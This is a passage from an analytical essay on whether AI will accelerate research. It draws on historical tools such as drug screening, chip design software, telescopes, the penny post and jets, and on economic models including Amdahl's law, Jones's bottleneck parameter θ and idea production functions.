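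Productivity therefore rose 50-fold, but the number of transistors on a chip rose 15,000-fold, so designing a chip took 300 times as much work. At 1981 productivity, the 2002 chip would have taken 125,000 designers a year. Transistor counts overstate the difficulty somewhat, because much of a modern chip is memory, which repeats the same small circuit millions of times. But even if the true rise in complexity were ten times smaller, hand layout would have been infeasible.

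Checking designs became the bottleneck instead. Each additional bit of memory doubles the number of states a chip can be in, so a chip with 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them, and a mistake that reaches customers can be expensive. In 1994 Intel set aside $475 million to replace Pentium processors that made rare errors in division. By the early 2000s, the industry's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* reported that verification engineers outnumbered designers, by two or three to one on the most complex chips.

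Shrinking transistors was mostly a problem of physics and manufacturing, which design software didn't solve. But companies would have had little reason to build factories for chips that nobody could design. Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold rise in chip researchers even with the gains from this software. Without it, the industry would have needed far more people or made much slower progress.

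Chip design is also one of the clearest cases of a tool that helps improve itself, because the design software runs on computers and each generation of chips provided more computing power for designing the next. Chips still improved at a steady rate while the number of engineers rose, without a sudden burst of the kind Hanson discussed.

### Particle physics

In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists photographed the tracks that particles left in chambers of liquid, and employed rooms full of people to search the pictures for unusual events. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second. A person who spent one second on each crossing would need more than a year to inspect a single second's crossings. Electronics and software inspect them instead, and keep roughly a thousand a second for further study. The data come too fast for ordinary computers,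 so CMS, one of the collider's two largest experiments, uses special circuits. US Particle Physics' *Particle Physicists Advance Artificial Intelligence* describes these circuits, as well as AI that tunes particle beams in place of human operators.

Bronwyn Hall (2025) discusses particle physics in a published comment on Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research. Jones summarises her case as being that computing radically improved key tasks in the field, but people still perform a high share of the important ones. He adds that new tools can create new tasks for people, which limits the share that machines perform.

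For example, the computers permanently discard almost all collisions, so physicists have to decide in advance which kinds to keep and make sure the software doesn't throw away the particle they are looking for. They also calibrate the detectors, simulate what known physics would produce, and estimate how far errors in the equipment or the simulation could distort the result. Some of these tasks existed in simpler forms when people searched photographs, but they have since become specialties. In 2015, a joint paper from the collider's two largest experiments, measuring the Higgs boson's mass, listed 5,154 authors. That number includes people who built and maintained the detectors, so it overstates how many worked on the measurement.

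Particle physics has no good equivalent of drugs per billion dollars. Computers made new kinds of experiment possible, including the kind that found the Higgs boson in 2012, 48 years after physicists predicted it. But they did not lead to a flood of discoveries, and the Large Hadron Collider has so far found no elementary particle beyond those in the standard theory. Perhaps there are none within its reach, in which case faster analysis would not have helped. To reach higher energies, physicists need larger machines, which take decades and billions of dollars to build. Even at the same energy, they need four times as much data to halve the random error in a measurement.

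Machine learning now helps with data taking, simulation and analysis throughout the field, but a draft plan from Brookhaven National Laboratory (BNL, 2025) describes AI that can reason scientifically as still emerging. One project the US Department of Energy selected in July 2026 will use AI to search for a muon turning into an electron, which is extremely rare if it happens at all, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). Physicists had identified this question as important long before the project was selected.

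### Three reasons a powerful tool may not speed up progress

The three fields depended on their tools to different degrees. According to Scannell and Bosley's model, drug companies would have lost fairly little by screening a tenth as many molecules, and might have gained if they had put the effort into better tests, because the number of molecules screened was not the main bottleneck. Without design software, chip companies would have hit a limit within a few years, because no affordable team could have drawn the next generation of chips. The software kept pace with the rising difficulty of design, so its contribution was very large even though the rate of progress only held steady. Particle physicists could not have run their modern experiments without computers, but the computers also created a great deal of new work that only people could do.

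A field can fit more than one of these patterns. Chip design software also created new human work in verification. Rising standards caused part of the decline in drug research productivity, and better tools may have partly offset their effect.

These patterns lead to different expectations for AI research. If AI speeds up a task that wasn't holding researchers back, as apparently happened with screening, even a thousandfold gain will change little. If AI research is becoming harder as quickly as chip design did, AI assistance could be indispensable without making progress any faster. The pattern in particle physics is the least certain guide, because it depends on machines being unable to do the new work they create. Physicists had to decide which collisions would be interesting because the circuits that selected collisions could not. An AI system that could make such decisions well might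 take over new tasks as they appeared, and there would then be no reason to expect the human share of the work to stay high.

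## Instruments and communication systems that did speed up discovery

Discovery did speed up after some earlier tools, although faster screening didn't bring more new drugs and chip design software only helped chips keep improving at their old rate. Within eighteen months of building his first telescope, Galileo had seen mountains on the Moon, four moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus, none of which anyone could make out with the naked eye. Economists have also measured gains from printing, cheaper letters and jet travel, though it is harder to tell how far those gains spread beyond the places that benefited most.

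### Printing, letters and jets

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had opened presses in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Yet economists have found no effect of printing on aggregate productivity or income per person. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, points out that the same was true of computers until the mid-1990s. He compared cities instead and found that those with a press before 1500 grew 60 percent faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities.

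Cities that got a printing press early had not grown faster than others in the century before. Printers might still have picked cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also used each city's distance from Mainz. At first only a few people in Mainz knew how to make the type, so presses spread outwards from there. Distance predicted which cities got a press early, but not how fast they had been growing, and the estimates based on distance also show a large effect of presses on city growth.

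City growth is only indirect evidence about discovery. The gains were concentrated in ports, where merchants could use printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. Dittmar thinks books probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which mostly travelled with skilled workers. The advantage built up more slowly after the first century of printing. One set of his estimates implies that printing made a city about 21 percent larger by 1600 and about 35 percent larger by 1800, which looks more like a one-time increase in size than a lasting rise in the growth rate.

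Cheap post is more closely connected to science, because scientists did much of their talking by letter. The surviving correspondence of Michael Faraday, who worked on electromagnetism, runs to more than 4,900 letters. In 1837 the physicist David Brewster told a friend that his last letter had been "so crammed with Science" that he had no room for a question about literature. Until 1840, British postage depended on distance, and a letter from London to Edinburgh cost more than a shilling (twelve pence). The government then introduced a single rate of one penny.

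Britain's penny post reform cut postage most between distant towns. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022) found where the scientists who published in Britain's leading scientific journal between 1830 and 1849 lived, and where the people they cited lived. They then used the network of post offices and postal roads to calculate the old postage between each pair. Citations rose most between scientists whose postage had fallen most. The reform removed about 70 percent of the shortfall in citations caused by distance-based communication costs.

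Citations show that scientists used each other's work, but not that they discovered more, so Hanlon and colleagues also looked at patents. They found that people in the towns whose postal connections improved most later filed more patents, even after allowing for population and transport. People in the 1840s had few other ways to communicate over long distances, so the effect of the reform is easier to isolate than that of a modern network such as BITNET. But the study compares towns, so it doesn't measure how much British invention increased in total.

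A flight from New York to San Francisco took 11 hours in 1951 and 5 hours 35 minutes in 1966. Pauly and Stipanicic (2021), in *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*, digitised airline timetables to measure how faster travel affected patents. Regulators controlled fares and routes at the time, so airlines could not add flights wherever research was booming. About 90 percent of the time saved came from faster aircraft. Between places more than 2,000 kilometres apart, travel time fell by 41 percent. This raised patent citations by 6.9 percent, accounting for about a third of the actual increase over those distances. Across all distances, the gain was 2.4 percent.

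Pauly and Stipanicic estimate a much larger effect on new patents. They attribute growth of 3.5 percent a year to better access to knowledge, nearly four-fifths of the total growth. Over fifteen years that compounds to about 68 percent more patents, which seems a lot to follow from 2.4 percent more citations. They compared research establishments whose access improved by different amounts, then applied the result to the whole country. If some establishments gained at the expense of others, the national effect would be smaller. Their evidence on where patenting grew is more convincing. Jets explain about 35 percent of the faster growth in the South and West, and the least innovative places gained more than the most innovative ones.

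### When scientists lost contact

When the First World War began in 1914, many scientists lost contact with colleagues they had relied on. A leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication before the war, but took about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

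*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examined papers from 160 journals. After World War I began in 1914, the share of citations to recent research from the opposing side fell by about 85 percent, relative to research from home. Citations to the other side's prewar research did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of the newer work rather than refusing to cite it.

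The economists then compared fields by how much each had depended on leading research from the other side. American biochemists had depended on it heavily, while American biologists had relied more on American work. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists in the more dependent fields also did less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents, so the loss affected progress as well as the number of papers. The result holds when chemists are excluded, so weapons research doesn't explain the decline.

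The war hurt the most productive scientists most. Scientists who depended on the top 1 percent of research, measured by citations, were hurt at least twice as much as those who depended on the top 3 percent. BITNET mostly helped middle-ranking universities, whereas the war cut off even leading scientists from their contacts.

This is strong evidence that scientists need to know what others are doing, but it doesn't mean that ever faster communication would bring similar gains. If a chemist's journal normally arrives after 26 days, a delay to 500 days puts him well over a year further behind, while instant delivery would gain him less than a month. Iaria and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty today is picking out the best research from the millions of papers published each year, which faster delivery doesn't solve.

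### Four instruments

New instruments have often led to bursts of discovery. Moons are one example, a small part of astronomy but easy to count. Galileo found Jupiter's four largest moons within about a week in January 1610. Astronomers found no more until 1655, when Christiaan Huygens discovered Titan with a better telescope. Giovanni Cassini found four more moons of Saturn between 1671 and 1684. The next discoveries came a century later, when William Herschel built much larger telescopes and found another four moons between 1787 and 1789. Astronomers quickly found what each generation of telescopes could show them, then had to wait for a better one.

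Microscopes took longer to produce major discoveries. Before them, people could see nothing much narrower than a human hair (Moerner, 2016). Scholars had microscopes by the 1620s, but Robert Hooke did not describe cells until 1665, and Antonie van Leeuwenhoek first saw bacteria in the 1670s. Progress then slowed, partly because the lenses blurred fine detail, and picked up after opticians made better ones in the early nineteenth century. Doctors needed even longer to benefit. Robert Koch and others showed that particular bacteria cause particular diseases only in the 1870s and 1880s, two centuries after Leeuwenhoek first saw bacteria. They also needed ways to stain bacteria and grow them in isolation.

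Later microscopes let scientists study new things. The editorial *Editor's view* lists five kinds of microscope whose inventors won Nobel Prizes between 1925 and 2014. Moerner's work, for example, got past the supposed 0.2-micrometre limit of light microscopes and let biologists watch individual molecules interact inside living cells.

X-ray crystallography produced results almost at once. In 1912 Max von Laue showed that crystals scatter X-rays in patterns that depend on how their atoms are arranged. By 1913 William and Lawrence Bragg were using these patterns to work out the structures of table salt and diamond. Over the following decades, researchers improved the method and solved the structures of more complicated molecules, including penicillin in 1945, DNA in 1953 and the first protein in 1958.

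Determining molecular structures later became routine. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, opened in 1971 with seven structures and had more than 200,000 by 2023, most of them determined with X-rays. A typical new structure today matters far less than the structure of DNA did, so the growth of the archive overstates the growth in knowledge. But AlphaFold's developers trained it on these structures, so many routine results together made a new kind of tool possible.

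DNA sequencing clearly sped up discovery in the study of ancient humans and rare diseases, but its effect on genetics as a whole is harder to judge because there is no good measure of progress for the field. In 1977 Frederick Sanger's group published the complete genome of a small virus, about 5,400 letters long. Scientists published a draft of the human genome, with about 3 billion letters, in 2001. Sequencing a person's genome cost around $100 million then and less than $1,000 two decades later. In 2010, geneticists discovered the Denisovans, a previously unknown group of ancient humans, from DNA in a finger bone. Doctors can now often identify the mutation behind a rare inherited disease in weeks. But common diseases turned out to involve thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, and it took decades before cheap sequencing seemed to help drug research.

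### The problem with studying only successes

The philosopher of science Alexander Krauss argues that new tools drive discovery in general. His *Discovery tools* (2026) analysed all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in science between 1901 and 2022, 149 of which were themselves methods or instruments. It identified ten tools, including X-ray diffraction and the electron microscope, that each led to at least four later prizewinning discoveries. His *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025) traced more than 350 fields to new methods and concluded that how quickly new fields open depends mainly on how quickly new tools appear. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) studied more than 750 major discoveries and found that even those usually attributed to luck tended to come soon after the tool that made them possible.

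These studies start with successes and look back at the tools behind them, so they can't show how often a new tool leads to a major discovery. Suppose scientists invent 1,000 instruments, and 20 of them lead to Nobel Prizes. If every prizewinner used one of those 20, a study of prizewinners would find a new instrument behind every prizewinning discovery, even though 98 percent of new instruments led to no prize. The screening machines that did so little for drug approvals were also powerful new tools, but tools with disappointing results are unlikely to appear in such a sample. Comparing prizewinners with each other, as *Discovery tools* does, doesn't solve this problem.

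About a quarter of the fields in Krauss's study, such as laser physics, are defined by a method, so it is not surprising that they began with that method.

The studies support the narrower claim that many major discoveries would have been impossible without a particular tool. They also show that inventors usually started with an obstacle they wanted to overcome. Ernst Ruska, for example, developed the electron microscope to get past the resolution limit that the wavelength of light sets on ordinary microscopes. A tool designed to remove such an obstacle is more likely to speed up discovery than one that improves whatever is easiest to improve.

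### New reach and cheaper work

The telescope let astronomers see things they could not see before, while screening machines mostly made existing work cheaper. One test of the difference is whether researchers could have got the same result earlier by hiring more people. Hiring more assistants would not have revealed Jupiter's moons without a telescope, but enough chemists could have tested by hand the molecules that screening machines test.

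If the difference matters, a tool that lets researchers see what they couldn't before should quickly lead to new kinds of discovery, even with few users. Discovery should then slow down once they have found most of what the tool can show, and speed up again when somebody improves it. A tool that makes existing work easier should mainly bring more of the same kinds of results, and should speed up progress only if that work was holding researchers back. A fair test would have to classify tools before looking at what they led to, and nobody has yet done this for a large sample.

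Telescopes and X-ray crystallography fit the prediction well. Microscopes fit it less well, because the first major discoveries took about forty years. The penny post and jets made it cheaper or quicker to do things people could already do, but they still seem to have increased invention, perhaps because distance had been holding people back.

Computers are the hardest case to classify because they made existing work faster, and that speed let meteorologists do something new. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather by hand. His own trial six-hour forecast took him about six weeks, and he estimated that keeping up with the world's weather would take 64,000 people. A forecast was useless if it was finished after the period it covered. In 1950, a team using an early electronic computer calculated 24-hour forecasts in about 24 hours, roughly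 fast enough to keep pace with the weather.

Sequencing crossed similar thresholds as its price fell, since hardly anyone would have paid $100 million to find one patient's mutation. PCR, a method for copying DNA and one of Krauss's ten tools, also crossed one. It made an existing laboratory task much faster and let scientists study traces of DNA that had been too small to analyse. Crossing a threshold doesn't guarantee continued acceleration. In recent decades, the range of useful weather forecasts has grown by about one day per decade, although the computers have become millions of times faster.

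These cases show that the precedent argument's third premise, that nobody measured an acceleration after new tools arrived, is false for some fields and periods. It may still be true of science as a whole. If a field that accounts for 1 percent of all research triples its speed for ten years, total progress rises by only 2 percent. If fields have bursts of progress at different times, the overall trend can look smooth.

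Much of what AI assistants do, such as writing code and analysing results, makes existing work cheaper. That could still extend what AI researchers can study if it let them run experiments that no team they could afford could carry out. AI research is also a single field, so a steady trend across all of science can't rule out a burst of discovery in AI research like the one that followed the telescope.

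## How bottlenecks limit the gain from faster tools

When a tool only makes existing work cheaper, simple arithmetic sets a limit on how much faster research can go.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes twelve months. The researchers spend three months reading and planning, four on calculations, three on experiments and two on writing up. If a computer makes the calculations instant, the project takes eight months. Freeing a third of the time makes research 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 times as fast.

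A computer that did the calculations only ten times faster would cut them to 0.4 months and the project to 8.4 months, making the project 1.43 times as fast. Further improvements to the computer could save at most the remaining 0.4 months.

If a task takes a share p of the time and a tool makes it k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

This is Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors would do little for programs that had to run partly in sequence. As k grows, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p). Making half the work instant doubles the speed, and a tenfold speed-up requires making 90 percent of it instant. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the researchers did their calculations while waiting for an experiment to finish, faster calculations might save no time.

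Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, applied this arithmetic to a hypothetical 36-month project. It has 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of waiting for biological processes that can't be sped up. If AI doubles the speed of everything except the waiting, the project takes 19.5 months. If AI makes the mental work 100 times as fast but doesn't speed up the laboratory work, the project takes 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. If robots also make the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast, it takes 3.6 months, including the 3 months of waiting.

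The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published claims, many of which concern narrow tasks. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about these figures, and seven thought they were too high for running experiments and for generating hypotheses.

### Benjamin Jones's model

Under Amdahl's law, the steps that a tool doesn't speed up take as long as before. But a laboratory that saves money on calculation could use it to hire more experimenters and finish those steps sooner. Benjamin Jones allows for this in his September 2025 model of AI in research. The "machines" in his model include microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers and AI.

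Jones measures the strength of the bottlenecks with a number called theta (θ). It describes how far plenty of work on one task can make up for too little on another. The lower θ is, the more the neglected tasks hold back the whole. In the model, the rate of progress depends on an average of the work done on all the tasks, and θ determines which kind of average. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, with an output of 1 on the first and 100 on the second:

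| θ | Kind of average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50.5 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 10 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 1 |

If the first output stays at 1 and the second rises without limit, their arithmetic and geometric means also rise without limit, but their harmonic mean never exceeds 2. The harmonic mean (θ = −1) corresponds to Amdahl's law because a project's total time is the sum of the times for its steps, which makes its overall speed a harmonic mean of the speeds of those steps.

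Suppose machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, and they account for a share s of research spending. Progress then speeds up by

multiple = (1 − s + s × λ<sup>−b</sup>)<sup>−1/b</sup>, where b = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

When θ is −1, b is one half, and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ √λ)². Salaries make up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones often sets s at one third. With that value, machines that are 100 times better make progress 2.04 times as fast, and infinitely good machines make it 2.25 times as fast.

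The speedup rises from 1.5 in the first example to 2.25 if the laboratory spends the money it saves on more researchers. Suppose machines again do a third of the work, and the twelve-month project costs $12 million, with $4 million going to machines and $8 million to people. Once the machine tasks are instant and free, eight months of human work remain, which gives the same speedup of 1.5. But the laboratory also has $4 million left over. If it uses that money to hire 50 percent more researchers, they finish the remaining work in about 5.3 months, which raises the speedup to 2.25.

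The second factor of 1.5 is less certain than the first. It assumes that 50 percent more people get 50 percent more done, which is unlikely if they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same experiment. Jones also assumes that hiring doesn't raise wages, but wages would rise if every laboratory tried to hire at once. Where a laboratory can't usefully add people, the gain from infinitely good machines is closer to a factor of 1.5.

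AI may also improve only some of the machines. Non-labour spending includes particle accelerators, laboratory buildings and chemicals, which better software doesn't replace. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, progress is only 1.44 times as fast. This would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones points out that raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, about the same multiple, would make living standards 50 times as high after 150 years. At 1.8 percent they would be about 15 times as high.

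### Better machines or more tasks

So far, people have kept all the tasks they started with. Progress can speed up much more if machines take over some of those tasks. The table below uses Jones's formula with θ at −1 and machines initially doing half of all tasks for a third of the spending. The first column gives the share of people's initial tasks that machines take over.

| Human tasks taken over | Machines as good as now | Ten times better | Infinitely good |
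|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | No limit |

With infinitely good machines, automating 90 percent of the human workload instead of 25 percent raises the limit on how much faster progress can go from 4 times to 225 times, because the remaining researchers and the money freed from other tasks can be concentrated on the last tenth. If the machines are no better than they are now, automating the whole workload makes progress only 2.25 times as fast. Automation brings a large gain only if the machines do the work far more cheaply than people would, and almost no gain if they are only slightly cheaper.

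Jones treats a tenfold increase in the rate of progress as the mark of transformative AI, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by roughly that much. Even infinitely productive machines would have to take over about half of human tasks to reach it. Machines that took over 60 percent would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's, and machines that took over 80 percent about ten times. Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If θ is −1 and more than half of researchers' tasks can't be done on a computer, even millions of geniuses would not bring a tenfold acceleration.

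Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a similar pattern when he models AI research. In his model, research effort becomes very large only if AI can do most of the tasks and does them efficiently. If AI becomes able to do more tasks but efficiency and computing power stay the same, its developer has to spread that computing power over more work.

A fast-moving field may also do little for the whole economy, because bottlenecks limit the gain again when fields combine, an effect Jones calls "double averaging down". If two equally important fields combine as a harmonic mean, and research in one becomes ten times as productive while the other doesn't change, the combined gain is a factor of 1.8. This is another reason not to infer from steady national growth that no field ever sped up.

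### How strong the bottlenecks are

These limits depend heavily on θ. With machines at a third of spending and no new automation, infinitely good machines would speed up progress by the following multiples:

| θ | Highest possible multiple |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2.25 |
| −0.64 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 11 |
| 0 | No limit |

Tadepalli's estimates use a value equivalent to a θ of −0.64. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an equation equivalent to a θ of 0, in which mental work has a weight of 0.7. In that equation, a thousandfold increase in mental work raises research effort about 126-fold, before any allowance for duplication. Much of the disagreement between these forecasts is therefore about whether θ is near −1 or near 0.

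The main evidence for −1 is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They used citations to rate individual researchers and inventors, then examined how a team's success depended on its members' ratings in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimate of θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. A team with one outstanding member and one mediocre member tended to perform closer to the level of the mediocre one.

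This is good evidence about teams, but the estimates come from differences between people. Applying them to machines assumes that a brilliant colleague and a very fast computer are limited by the same bottlenecks. There are reasons to doubt this. A famous scientist may save her best ideas for her own projects and give less attention to a joint paper, which would make the weaker author look like a bottleneck even if he wasn't one. The gaps between colleagues are also tiny compared with the improvement in computing. And a study of existing teams can't show how a field would reorganize its work over twenty years if one task took almost no time.

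Jones also suggests asking what happens when someone makes a mistake. A rocket without an engine doesn't fly, however good its other parts are, and one faulty line can crash a program. If failure at one task ruins the whole project, θ can't be above zero. But θ could be exactly zero, in which case progress has no ceiling, so this test doesn't show that the bottlenecks are strong enough to limit the gain from AI.

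*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily mental work can replace computing power in AI research. In one version of its model, the two are strong substitutes. In the other, which accounts for the increasing computing power that frontier experiments need, they are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. These opposite results show that the question is far from settled.

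### Why instant matrix inversion did not transform economics

Jones also draws evidence from past research tools. Regression is a standard way of measuring how one thing varies with others. He estimates that inverting the matrix for a single regression on a large dataset would take him his entire life by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. Yet economists' progress in understanding the economy has not sped up by anything close to that factor, which in his view "strongly points at low θ". He makes the same argument about telescopes, microscopes and AlphaFold.

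If θ is estimated this way, the model can't also independently support the precedent argument. That would be circular, because disappointing tools would be the evidence for a low θ, which would then be used to explain why tools disappoint. The model still makes the argument more precise by showing what θ would have to be and how the answer changes with the share of tasks. But the matrix example has to be convincing without the model.

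The example rules out a θ well above zero. If θ were one half and calculation took just 5 percent of spending, making it a million times cheaper would have sped up economics about 50,000-fold, which people would have noticed. The example is much less useful for telling a θ of 0 from a θ of −1. With the same 5 percent share, progress would have doubled if θ were 0 and risen by about 11 percent if θ were −1. Even a doubling, spread over forty years, is less than 2 percent a year. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the San Francisco Fed, asked whether statistical software had made economists' understanding advance ten times as fast. He thought not, but conceded that "it's hard to know what the measure is."

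The result also depends on how much calculation economists did before they had computers. If calculation had accounted for a third of spending, a θ of 0 would imply a hundredfold acceleration, which would have been easy to notice. Jones describes data analysis as a large share of economists' work, but that is true today partly because software made it so much easier. In 1940, economists used small datasets or chose questions that needed less arithmetic, rather than spending a lifetime inverting one matrix. Comparing a minute by computer with a lifetime by hand therefore exaggerates how much work computers saved them.

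Strong bottlenecks are only one explanation for a flat trend, even where a tool removed a great deal of work. The problems may have become harder at the same time. Jones's model has a separate term for rising difficulty, and he stresses that his multiples describe the initial jump in speed, before further progress has used up the easier ideas. For economic growth and Moore's law, he expects better AI to have a smaller effect in the long run than at first. A low θ and rising difficulty can produce the same flat line over fifty years, but they differ in the first few years after a powerful tool arrives. If θ is low, research speeds up little at any point, whereas rising difficulty should allow an early burst that fades. Statistical software arrived too gradually to show which of these happened.

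Slow adoption would also hide a gain. Early users of statistical software had to share a mainframe and learn to program it, and many had no large dataset to analyse. In the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues, all eight biomedical researchers rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit on acceleration, and six called it major or crucial. If slow adoption held back earlier tools, their history is a reason to expect a delay in AI's gains but not a limit on their size. The delay might be much shorter inside AI companies, which build the tools and employ people who want to use them.

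Finally, researchers can redesign their methods to make more use of the steps that have become fast. Statisticians once had to derive a formula to find out how uncertain an estimate was. Since the late 1970s, they have often had a computer repeat the analysis on thousands of random samples drawn from the same data, which replaces much of the mathematics with calculation. In the twelve-month project, instant calculation saves four months. If the researchers could also replace their three months of experiments with a simulation that runs almost instantly, the project would take only five months, making it 2.4 times as fast instead of 1.5.

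Amdahl's law leaves out this possibility because it assumes a fixed list of steps. Hebenstreit and colleagues also leave it out. They model faster versions of current methods but not the replacement of biological experiments with computer models, which they consider too hard to predict. Biomedical research could therefore take less time than their figure of 3.6 months. But redesign can also add human work, as it did in particle physics. Economists who can run a regression in seconds often run dozens of variations to check a result, and someone has to decide which ones are worth running and how to interpret the results.

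Given these alternatives, the matrix example is still good evidence that greatly speeding up one task doesn't transform a field by itself, but it isn't good evidence that θ is −1, or for any particular limit on what AI can do. A better test would vary the quality of the machines directly. Jones proposes using AI benchmarks that divide research into many small tasks, such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 separately graded parts. Experimenters could give research teams better or worse help with particular parts, then measure how much the finished work improved. This would estimate θ for machines, at least over the length of one project, but it wouldn't show how a field might reorganize over decades.

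Jones expects bottlenecks to be tighter in some fields than in others. In his San Francisco talk, he said that AI would probably have its largest effects where people already do all their work on a computer, as in developing algorithms, because nobody has to work in a laboratory. AI research is mostly work of this kind. It has its own bottlenecks, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour, data and several uses of computing power as candidates. But AI might take over most of an AI researcher's tasks, whereas statistical software never took over most of an economist's. With a θ of −1, the value least favourable to AI among these estimates, taking over 90 percent of the human tasks could still make progress up to 225 times as fast.

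## Helping researchers and replacing them in growth models

Benjamin Jones's multiples describe how much research speeds up when better machines arrive. Economists work out how long the speedup lasts using an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort, tools and the ideas already found.

### Tools that multiply researchers' effort

With a term for tools added, the equation that Bloom and colleagues suggest becomes

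growth rate of A = α × T × S × A<sup>−β</sup>

As before, A is the level of technology, S the number of researchers and α a constant, while β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new term, T, is the number by which tools multiply each researcher's effort, so if T is 2, fifty people do the work of a hundred. Bloom's working paper puts β at 3.4 for the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti use 3, citing the published version. If β is 3, the same percentage growth takes 2³ = 8 times as much effort once A has doubled.

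Suppose A grows by 1.5 percent a year and the number of researchers grows by 4.5 percent, which is just enough to offset the rising difficulty. A new tool then doubles T once. A's growth jumps to 3 percent, but this makes difficulty rise faster than the growing workforce can offset, so growth falls back toward 1.5 percent.

| Years after the tool arrives | Growth per year | Lead over the old path |
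|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 11% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 17% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 24% |
| Long run | 1.5% | 26% |

Growth returns to its old rate once A is 2<sup>1/3</sup> = 1.26 times as high as it would otherwise have been. Ideas are then twice as hard to find as they would have been, which cancels the doubling of effort. A tool that makes researchers twice as effective therefore raises the level of A by about a quarter but does not permanently raise its growth rate. A tool that made them a thousand times as effective would eventually raise the level tenfold.

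The same tool has a much larger effect in a field where ideas get harder to find more slowly. For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2, so doubling researchers' effectiveness would eventually make chip density 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times as high as it would otherwise be. That is about ten years of progress at the usual pace.

Real tools kept improving, of course. If T grows at a steady rate, then in the long run

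growth rate of A = (growth rate of T + growth rate of S) ÷ β

If better tools made researchers 3 percent more effective each year while A grew by 1.5 percent and S by 4.5 percent, then β must have been 5 instead of 3, since (3 + 4.5) ÷ 5 = 1.5. A's growth stays at 1.5 percent if tools keep improving by 3 percent a year, and falls to 0.9 percent if they stop improving. To double A's growth to 3 percent, tools would have to improve by 10.5 percent a year, three and a half times as fast as before.

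So AI that only continues the past improvement in tools will not accelerate growth, because the observed growth rate already includes that improvement. The more computers and other past tools did to keep growth from falling, the harder ideas must have become to find, and the less a given improvement in tools raises the long-run level now. With β at 5, doubling researchers' effectiveness raises that level by only 15 percent.

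### Machines that replace researchers

In these equations, research effort can grow only as fast as tools improve and the number of researchers rises. If machines could do the research themselves, a society could increase research effort by building more machines. New ideas would raise output, the extra output would pay for more machines, and the machines would find more ideas.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones work out when this loop leads to explosive growth. They treat research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and mostly assume bottlenecks, meaning θ is below zero.

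Suppose that θ is −1 and machine work is so plentiful that only the human tasks hold research back. If machines take over half of the human tasks, twice as many researchers are available for each remaining one. Half as many tasks remain and each takes half as long, so research goes four times as fast. This raises T in the equation from 1 to 4. If β is 3, A ends up about 59 percent higher in the long run, and growth returns to its old rate. Here, replacing researchers at some of their tasks has the same effect as helping them with their jobs.

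If automation never stops and machines take over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, T grows by 4 percent a year. With β at 3, A then grows by 1.3 percent a year even if the number of researchers never changes. After a century, people would do only about 13 percent of the tasks they started with, and A would still be growing at the same rate. This requires machine capacity to grow quickly enough that machines don't become the bottleneck.

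Research could therefore be automated continuously and very extensively while the growth rate stays flat. Growth would speed up only if machines took over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year than before.

Explosive growth depends on the strength of the loop between ideas and machines. It is easiest to calculate when θ is 0, which means that no task puts a ceiling on progress. Let p be the share of production tasks that machines do, and r their share of research tasks. If A rises by 1 percent, the economy can eventually support 1 ÷ (1 − p) percent more machines. If the number of machines rises by 1 percent, research effort rises by r percent, and A eventually rises by r ÷ β percent. Multiplying the two gives

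feedback = r ÷ ((1 − p) × β)

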